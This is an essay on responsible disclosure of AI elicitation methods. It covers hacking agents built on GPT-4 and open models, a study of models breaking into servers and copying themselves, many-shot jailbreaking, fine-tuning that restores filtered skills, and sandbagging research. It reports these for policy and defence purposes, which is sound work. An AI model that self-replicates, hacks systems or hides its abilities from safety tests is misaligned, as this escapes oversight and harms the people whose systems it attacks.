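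Private sharing works less well when nobody knows who the useful defenders are. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 teams to their first hacking contest, and only two accepted. None of the nine startups they invited took part. Four other teams volunteered, and one of them built CAI, the agent that finished highest. An organiser who had relied on a list of trusted experts would have missed it. In November 2024 AISI announced a bounty for new agent scaffolds to help assess dangerous capabilities. An evaluator running such a programme can ask for help publicly and still keep the submissions private.

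Mistakes in a method are also harder to find in private. Le and colleagues could test their steering method on models from *The Elicitation Game* because Hofstätter's team had released them. A trusted group might have made the same correction, but only if it included someone with the right idea. Publication also reaches makers of open-weight models, who are too numerous and scattered for an inventor to warn them all. They can then test their next release with the new method, although this does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

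Offices with exposed servers are even more numerous. Most of them need a warning that attacks will come sooner, and patches and detection products from companies that can use the elicitation method, but they don't need the method themselves. The inventor could give the method to those companies and publish only the warning.

The harm from keeping a method secret also depends on which danger the test is for. In a test for misuse, if only a few trusted people know the method, most criminals lack it too, so a test without it may still measure the present danger fairly well until somebody rediscovers it. This doesn't hold for a model that acts harmfully on its own, because it might use an ability its testers failed to elicit, even if no criminal knew how to elicit it. Every team that tests for this danger therefore needs the best available methods, including teams the inventor doesn't know.

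Methods for exposing sandbagging are among the safer elicitation methods to publish for defenders. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes techniques that require access to a model's internals, and anyone with that access could already recover a hidden skill by fine-tuning. The paper warns that someone could use its results to train a model that hides its abilities better. That would mostly help a dishonest developer who wanted a dangerous model to pass a safety test.

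## What have AI researchers released, delayed or withheld?

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an AI agent could exploit flaws in real software, but they kept its instructions private. They tested it on 15 flaws that were already public, which intruders can still use against unpatched systems. The agent ran on GPT-4 and could read the public description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries each, and 40% of its individual tries succeeded. Nine other models exploited none of them. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one.

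### A prompt withheld at OpenAI's request

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts publicly, so they share the prompts only on request. They also had their own ethical reasons for withholding the prompts, and they regarded doing so as normal practice, citing OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as an example.

The paper still reveals most of the design. It names the public software the agent was built on, lists the tools, and says the whole agent took 91 lines of code. The missing part is a prompt of 1,056 tokens, or perhaps 800 words, which the paper summarizes in one sentence.

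In a study of website hacking by the same group, leaving out the detailed prompt roughly halved the success rate, according to *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023). Each run on the 15 flaws cost $3.52, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average at a 40% success rate. If leaving out the prompt also halved that rate to 20%, the average would rise to $17.60, still less than the $25 that Fang and colleagues estimated for a human expert. An attacker could also have tried writing his own prompt. This estimate assumes that the prompt improves the odds equally for every flaw. If GPT-4 could never exploit some of the flaws without it, withholding the prompt protected more than these costs suggest.

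The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, because the method worked with only one of the ten models tested, GPT-4. The researchers had warned OpenAI, the only company that could monitor or restrict what its customers did with GPT-4. They report that OpenAI asked them to withhold the prompts, but not whether it did anything else.

Withholding the prompt also made the result harder to check. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusions later that month, noting that the data set was small and contained mostly flaws in web software. The agent could also search the web, and a reader who can't rerun it can't tell how often it simply found someone else's exploit.

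Fang and colleagues had the same trouble with another team's hacking agent, which seemed to do much worse than theirs. Its details were private, so they couldn't explain the gap. They guessed that it was mostly due to the prompt, which they withheld for their own agent. Happe and colleagues later listed the Fang paper and two others by the same group as impossible to reproduce, and judged that the missing details had reduced the papers' impact.

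In June 2024 the same group reported that teams of agents could exploit real flaws that the agents hadn't been told about, which made the earlier 7% success rate without descriptions less reassuring. Schneier posted the abstract on his blog under the title *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*. According to Happe and colleagues, the group again withheld its prompts and code, along with the background documents it had given the agents.

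*ReproBench* (2026) tested five models on 30 known flaws, including some in network devices. The agents had to get the vulnerable software running before they could attack it. With three tries at each flaw, they fully succeeded in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw. This result isn't comparable with the 87% from 2024, because the researchers in that test had set up the targets in advance. GLM-5.2, a successor to the open-weight GLM-5, had the highest average score, ahead of a commercial Claude model. If a researcher had a similar method today, writing to one company would not reach everyone who needed to respond.

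### Agents published in full

Happe and colleagues published everything about their agent, hackingBuddyGPT, including its code, the vulnerable machines they tested it on and the logs of its runs. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux computer and tries to take full control of the machine. Running on GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded in 33% to 83% of the test cases, depending on how the researchers handled its memory and whether they gave it hints. A professional tester with about five minutes per case succeeded in 75% of them.

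The researchers wanted others to be able to compare models under the same conditions. They also wanted to help penetration testers, who spend most of their time on known flaws and insecure settings. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no autonomous hacking agent for sale on criminal markets, though they thought one was bound to appear. If none was for sale, the release may have given some criminals a tool they couldn't yet buy. It probably helped skilled intruders only a little, since a professional did about as well by hand, but it might have helped novices more.

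Palisade Research, which ran the hacking contest between agents and human teams, made a similar choice with a more alarming result, publishing its prompts, setup scripts and run records from more than 1,000 experiments. Its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether a model could break into a computer, copy its own parameters there and start a working copy of itself. An open-weight model from the Qwen family did all of this on one test server in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

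Because Palisade published the records, a sceptic can check what the model did in a successful run, which nobody can do from Fang and colleagues' paper. Such checks are very useful for a claim this surprising. But no provider can monitor or withdraw a downloaded Qwen model, so people who might misuse the prompts face fewer obstacles than GPT-4 users did in 2024. The researchers also chose the flaws in the test servers, and a real target might have no flaw that the agent could find and exploit. How much the published setup would help a criminal depends mainly on how well it works outside the laboratory, which the 19% doesn't measure.

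Some AI researchers who release testing tools have borrowed the security argument. *garak* (2024) introduced a free program that probes language models for weaknesses, and it compares the program to Metasploit. The paper acknowledges that the release may help malicious users at first, but predicts that models will become safer over time, because in computer security, published exploits have motivated research on countermeasures.

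The comparison suits garak fairly well, since many of its probes try to make a model produce output that its developer wants to prevent, and the developer can respond to those as it would to a jailbreak. The argument also depends on people reporting the weaknesses they find. The argument would be weaker for a scaffold that makes a model better at hacking, because there is usually no patch for that.

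### When developers could prepare first

Anthropic followed something close to coordinated disclosure in April 2024, when it published a jailbreak that used very long prompts and worked on its own models and those of other companies. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that Anthropic first briefed other AI developers and put countermeasures in place on its own systems.

This resembles warning a vendor about a flaw, because each developer could act to protect its own hosted models before the public heard. But one jailbreak affected several companies at once, as Dirty Frag later affected several Linux distributors, so every company had to keep the secret. Anthropic mentions countermeasures only on its own systems. Other developers may have needed more time.

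Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it for biology and hacking, and the test itself produced a more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build a similar one from scratch.

They acknowledged that describing their procedure could help such an attacker. They published it because they shared only high-level details and thought transparency was worth the remaining risk. The paper names the broad kinds of training, describes the sources of data and reports how much each approach helped. It doesn't include the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's model card, an internal safety group reviewed the tests before the release and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's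 "High" risk level.

The fine-tuned models were probably the most important thing to withhold. An attacker who had them could have skipped the expensive training, whereas one who has only the paper still needs the data, computers and people. The outline gave away less, because researchers had already shown that further training removes refusals, and "uncensored" versions of other open models were available online.

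For hacking, there was little to withhold. The special training raised scores by less than the margin of error, and no other approach added more than four percentage points. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. These negative results help both testers and attackers decide where to focus their effort, but publishing a list of methods that barely work is fairly safe.

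Leaving out the details had drawbacks here too. Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach before releasing open-weight models, but those developers will have to work out much of it again. Outsiders also can't check how strong the training was. The paper lists several reasons the training may have fallen short, including small data sets and simple scaffolds.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. The company restricted a model rather than a prompt, so its decision is more like the vetted sale of Cobalt Strike than Fang and colleagues' decision to keep their prompt private.

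Restricting a model makes elicitation methods for it less dangerous to publish, as long as outsiders have no comparable model. This protection is temporary. *MemoHarness* found that a scaffold tuned on one model improved six others, so methods published while a model is restricted may become useful to everyone once a similar open-weight model appears. An author who relies on the restriction should consider how long that protection is likely to last.

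### What most authors do

These cases attracted attention partly because somebody explained the decision. Most papers on hacking agents explain much less. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that introduced such agents, and the current version covers work from 2023 to June 2026:

| What the paper said about release | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
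| Printed the attack prompts but didn't release the code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or limited access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not say | 23 | 43% |

Even if the 23 papers that don't mention release withheld everything, half of all the papers in the audit published code or prompts that an attacker could use. Someone who wants a hacking agent therefore has at least 21 to choose from, and withholding another makes little difference unless it is much better than the public ones. The audit left out benchmarks and capability evaluations, so these shares may not apply to professional evaluators.

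More than half of the papers (57%) mentioned that somebody could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a specific measure against it. Far more (91%) described precautions for the researchers' own laboratories, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, but these do not protect anyone once the agent is public. Only two papers pointed out that better models would make their agents more dangerous.

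Researchers also rarely notified providers. Nine of the papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, but none reported telling the model's provider. Only one paper reported finding a conventional software vulnerability, and the researchers told the vendor. One case proves little, but it is consistent with researchers having adopted the custom of warning vendors about software flaws without extending it to models. The methods in some of the nine papers may have been so well known that the provider would have learned nothing new from a report. Three papers did report contacting providers about dangerous capabilities, as Fang and colleagues had.

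Happe and Cito's scoring treats limited access as a safeguard and public code as the lack of one. Yet in their work with Kaplan, they released their own agent and criticised Fang and colleagues for withholding theirs. I think these positions are consistent, because a release can reduce safety and still be worthwhile. But they show why it would be hard to agree on a single score for responsible publication. An author can also reduce the risk by telling defenders how to recognise the agent, much as Bejtlich asked of people who publish attack tools. Only four of the 54 papers gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

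By 2026, six leading security conferences had ethics requirements and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. Of the conferences audited, USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must weigh the harms and benefits for everyone affected, state their decision to go ahead, and list either the measures they took or the risks that remain. These rules mainly make authors explain their decisions, and an author could meet all of them and still release every line of code. NDSS, another of the six, tells authors to address possible harm from publication as well as harm from the research itself.

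These rules don't apply to an evaluator that posts a report on its own website. METR has published its elicitation guidelines and AISI has published its protocol, so both are willing to share general instructions for running tests. But an outsider can't tell from these documents what either organisation would do with a method that made a model far better at hacking.

### More attacks than defences

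AI security researchers may publish so many attacks partly because journals and conferences reward it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 distinct papers about attacks and 518 about defences among those cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a separate set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

Zhang suggests attack papers are easier to write and to get accepted. An attack needs to work only once to be interesting, whereas reviewers expect a defence to survive every attack they can think of. The papers from security conferences fit this explanation, with about two attacks for every defence, but those from AI conferences were nearly balanced. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the literature probably omits some of them.

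His main caveat is that he counted the works that other authors chose to cite, which may not represent the whole field. The ratio also depends heavily on which overviews are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 overviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one overview of attacks on image classifiers and similar systems lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out one about provable defences instead raises it to 1.92.

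Zhang also does not claim that the numbers should be equal. A young field may need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, and one good defence can counter many attacks. But he argues that the field's youth alone doesn't explain the gap, which grew when the field was growing fastest, when one would expect it to shrink. His figures can't show whether any particular attack should have stayed private, but they suggest that the profession rewards publishing attacks, so customs that depend on withholding them will be hard to maintain.

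### Why these cases can't settle the question

In each of these cases where researchers tested a method, they published the result. They disagreed about releasing the parts that would let a reader repeat the test, such as prompts, code or fine-tuned parameters. The researchers who did the work made that decision, and when OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues to keep their prompts private, it relied on their cooperation.

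The researchers who withheld something also set no deadline for releasing it comparable to the 90-day limit for software flaws, perhaps because there was no patch to wait for. A prompt written for GPT-4 has surely lost most of its danger by now, because later models do more with less help, but it has lost much less of its value for checking the original result.

These cases don't show whether withholding prevented any harm. Nobody counted attacks that used the published agents, or attacks that would have used the private ones had they been released. The models also improved so quickly that a rise in AI-assisted hacking after 2024 would be weak evidence about the effect of withholding one prompt. And the known cases are a biased sample. Researchers who withhold part of a method usually say so in a paper, but those who keep a dangerous method entirely secret leave no record, so any cases where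 complete secrecy worked would be missing.

Researchers could measure how long withholding a method delays others by giving several teams a paper that leaves out its method, asking them to match the result, and recording how long each team takes. Withholding the method protects very little if most teams succeed in a weekend, but a delay of six months would give defenders time to act on the warning. The experiment would need a recent method and current models, because a team could probably repeat Fang and colleagues' result today with a newer model and its own prompt.

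## How should an author decide what to release?

Security researchers have argued over what to release for longer than AI evaluators have, and they still have no general rule. CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosures for nearly three decades, says in *Why this guide* that many of the controversies over disclosure have no single right answer. Caudill reached the same view about attack tools in 2020, but he offered authors a test.

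Caudill judges a release only by its effects on people. The author's own interests count no more than anyone else's, and good intentions don't excuse a bad result. He first asks whether an attacker of average skill could work out the exploit without the tool, and how likely attackers are to use it. If a patch exists, he asks whether users have had time to install it and whether the tool would persuade more of them to do so. If there is no patch, he asks whether the tool would bring one sooner and whether users have a workaround. He also asks whether users could find out that they are vulnerable without the tool, and whether the author could protect them without telling attackers everything.

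These questions don't always produce an answer. Caudill once published the mistakes he had found in a piece of ransomware's encryption. Publishing them could help victims recover their files, but it also showed the criminals what to fix. A couple of years later, he still wasn't sure he had done the right thing.

There is rarely a patch for an elicitation method, so an author has to ask more broadly whether anyone could respond to the method, and how. Instead of asking whether users can tell that they are vulnerable, the author asks whether testers can tell that their scores are too low. Caudill also asks whether withholding a tool would create a false sense of security. Withholding an elicitation method could do the same if testers don't have it.

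### Advice for evaluators

Canada's AI safety institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for NAAIMES, the international network of evaluators. The institute recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding datasets with dangerous contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help malicious users, and test questions that developers might train on.

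How much detail to share also depends on the audience. The public should get enough detail to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and a developer may need everything, including the weaknesses found. An evaluator with a new jailbreak would send it to the developer or a government institute and give the public only a general description.

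The advice is much less clear about elicitation that isn't adversarial. Suppose an evaluator finds a better way to choose among a model's answers. If she finds it during a maths test, it is part of her method, and she should describe it fully enough for others to repeat the test. If she finds it during a test of misuse, the institute advises withholding anything in the protocol that could help malicious users. But the technique and its potential readers are the same in both cases, so the kind of test shouldn't decide how much she publishes.

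An author could instead follow these steps, and a reviewer could ask for her evidence at each one:

1. Measure what the method adds to the best public alternative, on harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and on at least one open-weight model.
2. Estimate who could use the method but doesn't already have it.
3. List the people who could respond to it, what they could do, and how long they would need.
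4. Decide about each part of the work separately. Publish it unless it would give misusers something that they couldn't easily get from the other published parts.
5. If the people on the list need time to prepare, tell them before publishing.
6. Write down which fact would change the decision, and set a date to check it.

The second and third steps provide the estimates needed to weigh added harm against avoided harm. The first step may make the other steps unnecessary, because a method that adds almost nothing to methods already public isn't worth a long debate.

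### The parts of a release

An author who withholds her code can still publish most of what she learned. Elicitation work has up to seven parts, which are useful to different readers:

| Part | For a reader who checks the claim | For a reader who misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Shows what to test for, but not whether the claim is true | Shows that the goal is possible |
| Size of the gap, with baseline and cost | Helps her judge whether her own tests are too weak | Shows whether the method is worth the effort |
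| Idea | Lets her look for errors in the reasoning and try to rebuild the method | Lets a skilled person, or a less skilled one with an AI assistant, rebuild it |
| Prompts | Let her rerun the test if she has the other parts | Save trial and error, and may be the whole method |
| Code | Lets her repeat the test closely and look for mistakes | Provides a working tool to anyone who can install it |
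| Fine-tuning data | Lets her see whether the training included test questions | Saves the work of collecting it, and may itself contain dangerous knowledge |
| Tuned weights | Let her try the finished model on new tasks | Provide the skill without any training |

The result and the size of the gap are usually the safest parts to publish and the most useful to governments. The gap needs a margin of error. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If a method raises such a score by three points, the increase may be due to chance.

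The idea behind a method is the hardest part to classify. For some methods, such as retaining a model's reasoning between requests, a one-sentence description is enough for a competent programmer to build the rest. If an author publishes the idea for such a method, she gains little by withholding the code. She can test whether her method is of this kind by giving a coding agent her draft description and comparing its result with hers.

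Withholding the code makes a claim harder to trust. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, argues that people who disclose weaknesses in machine learning should try harder to provide exploits, partly because existing demonstrations tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system. With a working attack, readers can test whether the danger is real.

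A sceptic can check a method that hasn't been released by writing new tasks and watching the author's agent attempt them. Suppose the author claims a 70% success rate, and the sceptic suspects it is really 40%, the rate for public methods. They agree on 30 new tasks. The agent has about a 96% chance of solving at least 17 of them if its true rate is 70%, but only about a 5% chance if it is 40%. The sceptic should also read the transcripts, since the agent may have found a solution on the web instead of working it out. This kind of test doesn't help people build on the method, but it deals with much of the doubt that followed earlier decisions to withhold prompts.

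### Whom to tell

A method that works on one developer's models often works on others, so the author may have a dozen companies to warn. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness. The author therefore has to contact each company, and the forms differ greatly. One has seven fields and another has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that contacting a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

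FLARE-AI is a website where someone reporting a flaw fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and chooses who should receive it. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others and uses that proposal's broad definition of a flaw. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations, but users could download their reports and send them to the others themselves.

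CERT/CC, one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI, says in *An Overview of the Coordination Process* that it can help when a problem may affect several vendors and the reporter doesn't know which ones. Its experience with AI suggests that this is common. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reporters notice a problem in one model but don't look for the same weakness elsewhere. CERT/CC can do that search, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, and add the flaw to the CVE catalogue so that businesses that build on their models hear about it.

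These channels would probably accept some elicitation methods but not others. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A jailbreak easily fits this definition. A scaffold that makes a model better at hacking fits if it lets a customer break the developer's rules, but a penetration tester may use the same scaffold with permission. FLARE-AI also accepts hazards, which it defines as conditions that may lead to an incident, so a report on a hacking scaffold could probably be filed as a hazard. A better way to sample answers to maths questions violates no policy, so it doesn't belong in these channels.

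*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) instead defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Under this definition, hacking ability far beyond what the developer expected might count as a flaw even if no user had broken a rule. But the flaw would be the ability, and the method that revealed it would be evidence. The CVE catalogue wouldn't cover a general method either, because it lists weaknesses in products.

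Many companies' own reporting channels are narrower. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Among companies that make the models, only 8% had no channel. But just three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them as vulnerabilities. Google rejected them partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Both reasons apply even more strongly to a scaffold. Google's separate channel for abuse risks would be a better place to send a scaffold.

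For a method that isn't a flaw, I think the best first contact is usually a government institute that tests models, such as AISI. Its staff do elicitation themselves, so they can judge whether the method is new, and they already work with several developers. The Canadian institute also lists the members of its network among the trusted parties who could receive jailbreak methods.

An author can first tell organisations only the result and the size of the gap, then give the full method only to those who explain what they would do with it. This reduces the risk of a leak. If she sends full details to 12 organisations and each has a 3% chance of leaking them, there is about a 31% chance that at least one will.

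### A general sampling method

In the first of three invented cases, an evaluator finds a new way to choose the best of several answers. It raises a model's average score from 60% to 74% on a wide range of tasks. But the best public method already reaches 72% with the same amount of computing, so the new one adds only two points for a reader who keeps up with the field. She finds about the same gain on hacking tasks and with an open-weight model.

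Developers gain the most, since they can train their models on the better answers, but two points is a small improvement and they would probably find the method themselves. Ordinary users and criminals gain equally little. The method only makes good answers more likely, so there is nothing to repair and nobody would use a delay to prepare. Delay would do a little harm, since other evaluators would keep reporting scores that are slightly too low.

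An author should publish the method and the code immediately, without giving private notice first, and withhold only the test questions she wants to reuse.

The decision would change if the method scored 30 points higher than the best public alternative instead of two. Evaluators would then need to rerun tests that companies and governments rely on, and delaying release by a few months would give them time to do so. Deciding whom to tell would also be harder, because a developer given private notice could use the method to strengthen its safeguards, but also to build a more powerful model before its competitors did. An author who worries about the pace of AI development could give the method to a government institute, which could test each developer's models and tell the developer its new score without revealing the method.

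### A scaffold tuned for attack

In the second case, an evaluator spends four months building an agent scaffold for breaking into computer networks. With an open-weight model, it gets into half of the realistic test networks she tries, compared with a fifth for the best public scaffold. A coding agent can't rebuild it from her description alone.

Criminals who can run an agent but couldn't have built this one gain the most. Expert groups save some months of work. Penetration testers also gain, as do software companies that could use the scaffold to find flaws in their own products. Providers of hosted models can watch for customers who use the scaffold, but nobody can change the downloaded copies of the open-weight model. Defenders' main option is therefore to fix the flaws that the agent exploits.

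A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make those repairs. Suppose the agent finds 60 serious new flaws in popular open-source programs, and the volunteers who maintain them can handle ten extra reports a month. Writing the patches would take six months, and organisations would then need several more months to install them. Sending all 60 reports on the first day wouldn't speed this up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the OpenSSL project's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. It also reports that Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026 because so many people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. The evaluator could help by checking for duplicates and sending a tested patch with each report. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to speed up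 the repair of such flaws. If it doubled the number of reports that maintainers could handle, the patches would take three months.

She should publish the result, the size of the gap and the kinds of weakness the agent exploited, so that organisations know what to fix first. She should withhold the central idea, the prompts and the code from the public, but share them with a government institute and a few companies that can find and repair flaws at scale. She should review the decision every three months, because her advantage over public scaffolds may not last.

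She should reverse this decision if a public alternative works nearly as well. If a free agent running on a newer model also gets into half of the test networks, her code offers criminals very little that is new, while small security firms outside the private group still can't use it. She should then release the code with instructions for detecting it, even if some of the 60 flaws still have no patch, but leave out the details of those flaws.

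### A recipe that restores a dangerous skill

In the third case, a developer releases an open-weight model after filtering its training data to remove the knowledge behind a dangerous skill. Months later, a researcher restores the skill by fine-tuning the model. The training costs $2,000, but preparing the data takes a specialist three months.

People who have some technical ability but lack the specialist's knowledge would gain the most from a full release. The developer, its competitors and governments also gain something important by learning that they can't rely on this kind of filtering. To learn that, they need the result and perhaps the cost, but most of them don't need the recipe.

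The developer can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so it can only improve its next model or decide not to release that model's parameters. Delaying publication by 90 days would give the developer time to reconsider an upcoming release, but the existing copies would be just as easy to fine-tune after the delay. Coordinated disclosure therefore doesn't work here in its usual form, because there is no obvious date when publishing the fine-tuning recipe becomes safe.

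She should immediately warn the developer, a government institute and other developers that use the same filtering. After giving them a short time to review planned releases, she should publish the finding that fine-tuning can restore the skill, and roughly what that costs. She should keep the data, tuned weights and training details private indefinitely. Once the institute has confirmed the result, she should delete the weights, because anyone who stole them would have the skill without needing the data or the $2,000.

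Whether to release the training details depends on what else people can download. If another open-weight model already has the same skill without fine-tuning, people who want that skill will use that model, and the details add little to what they can do. The researcher could then publish the training procedure so that every developer can test its filters. She should still withhold the data if it explains the dangerous subject more clearly than the other model does.
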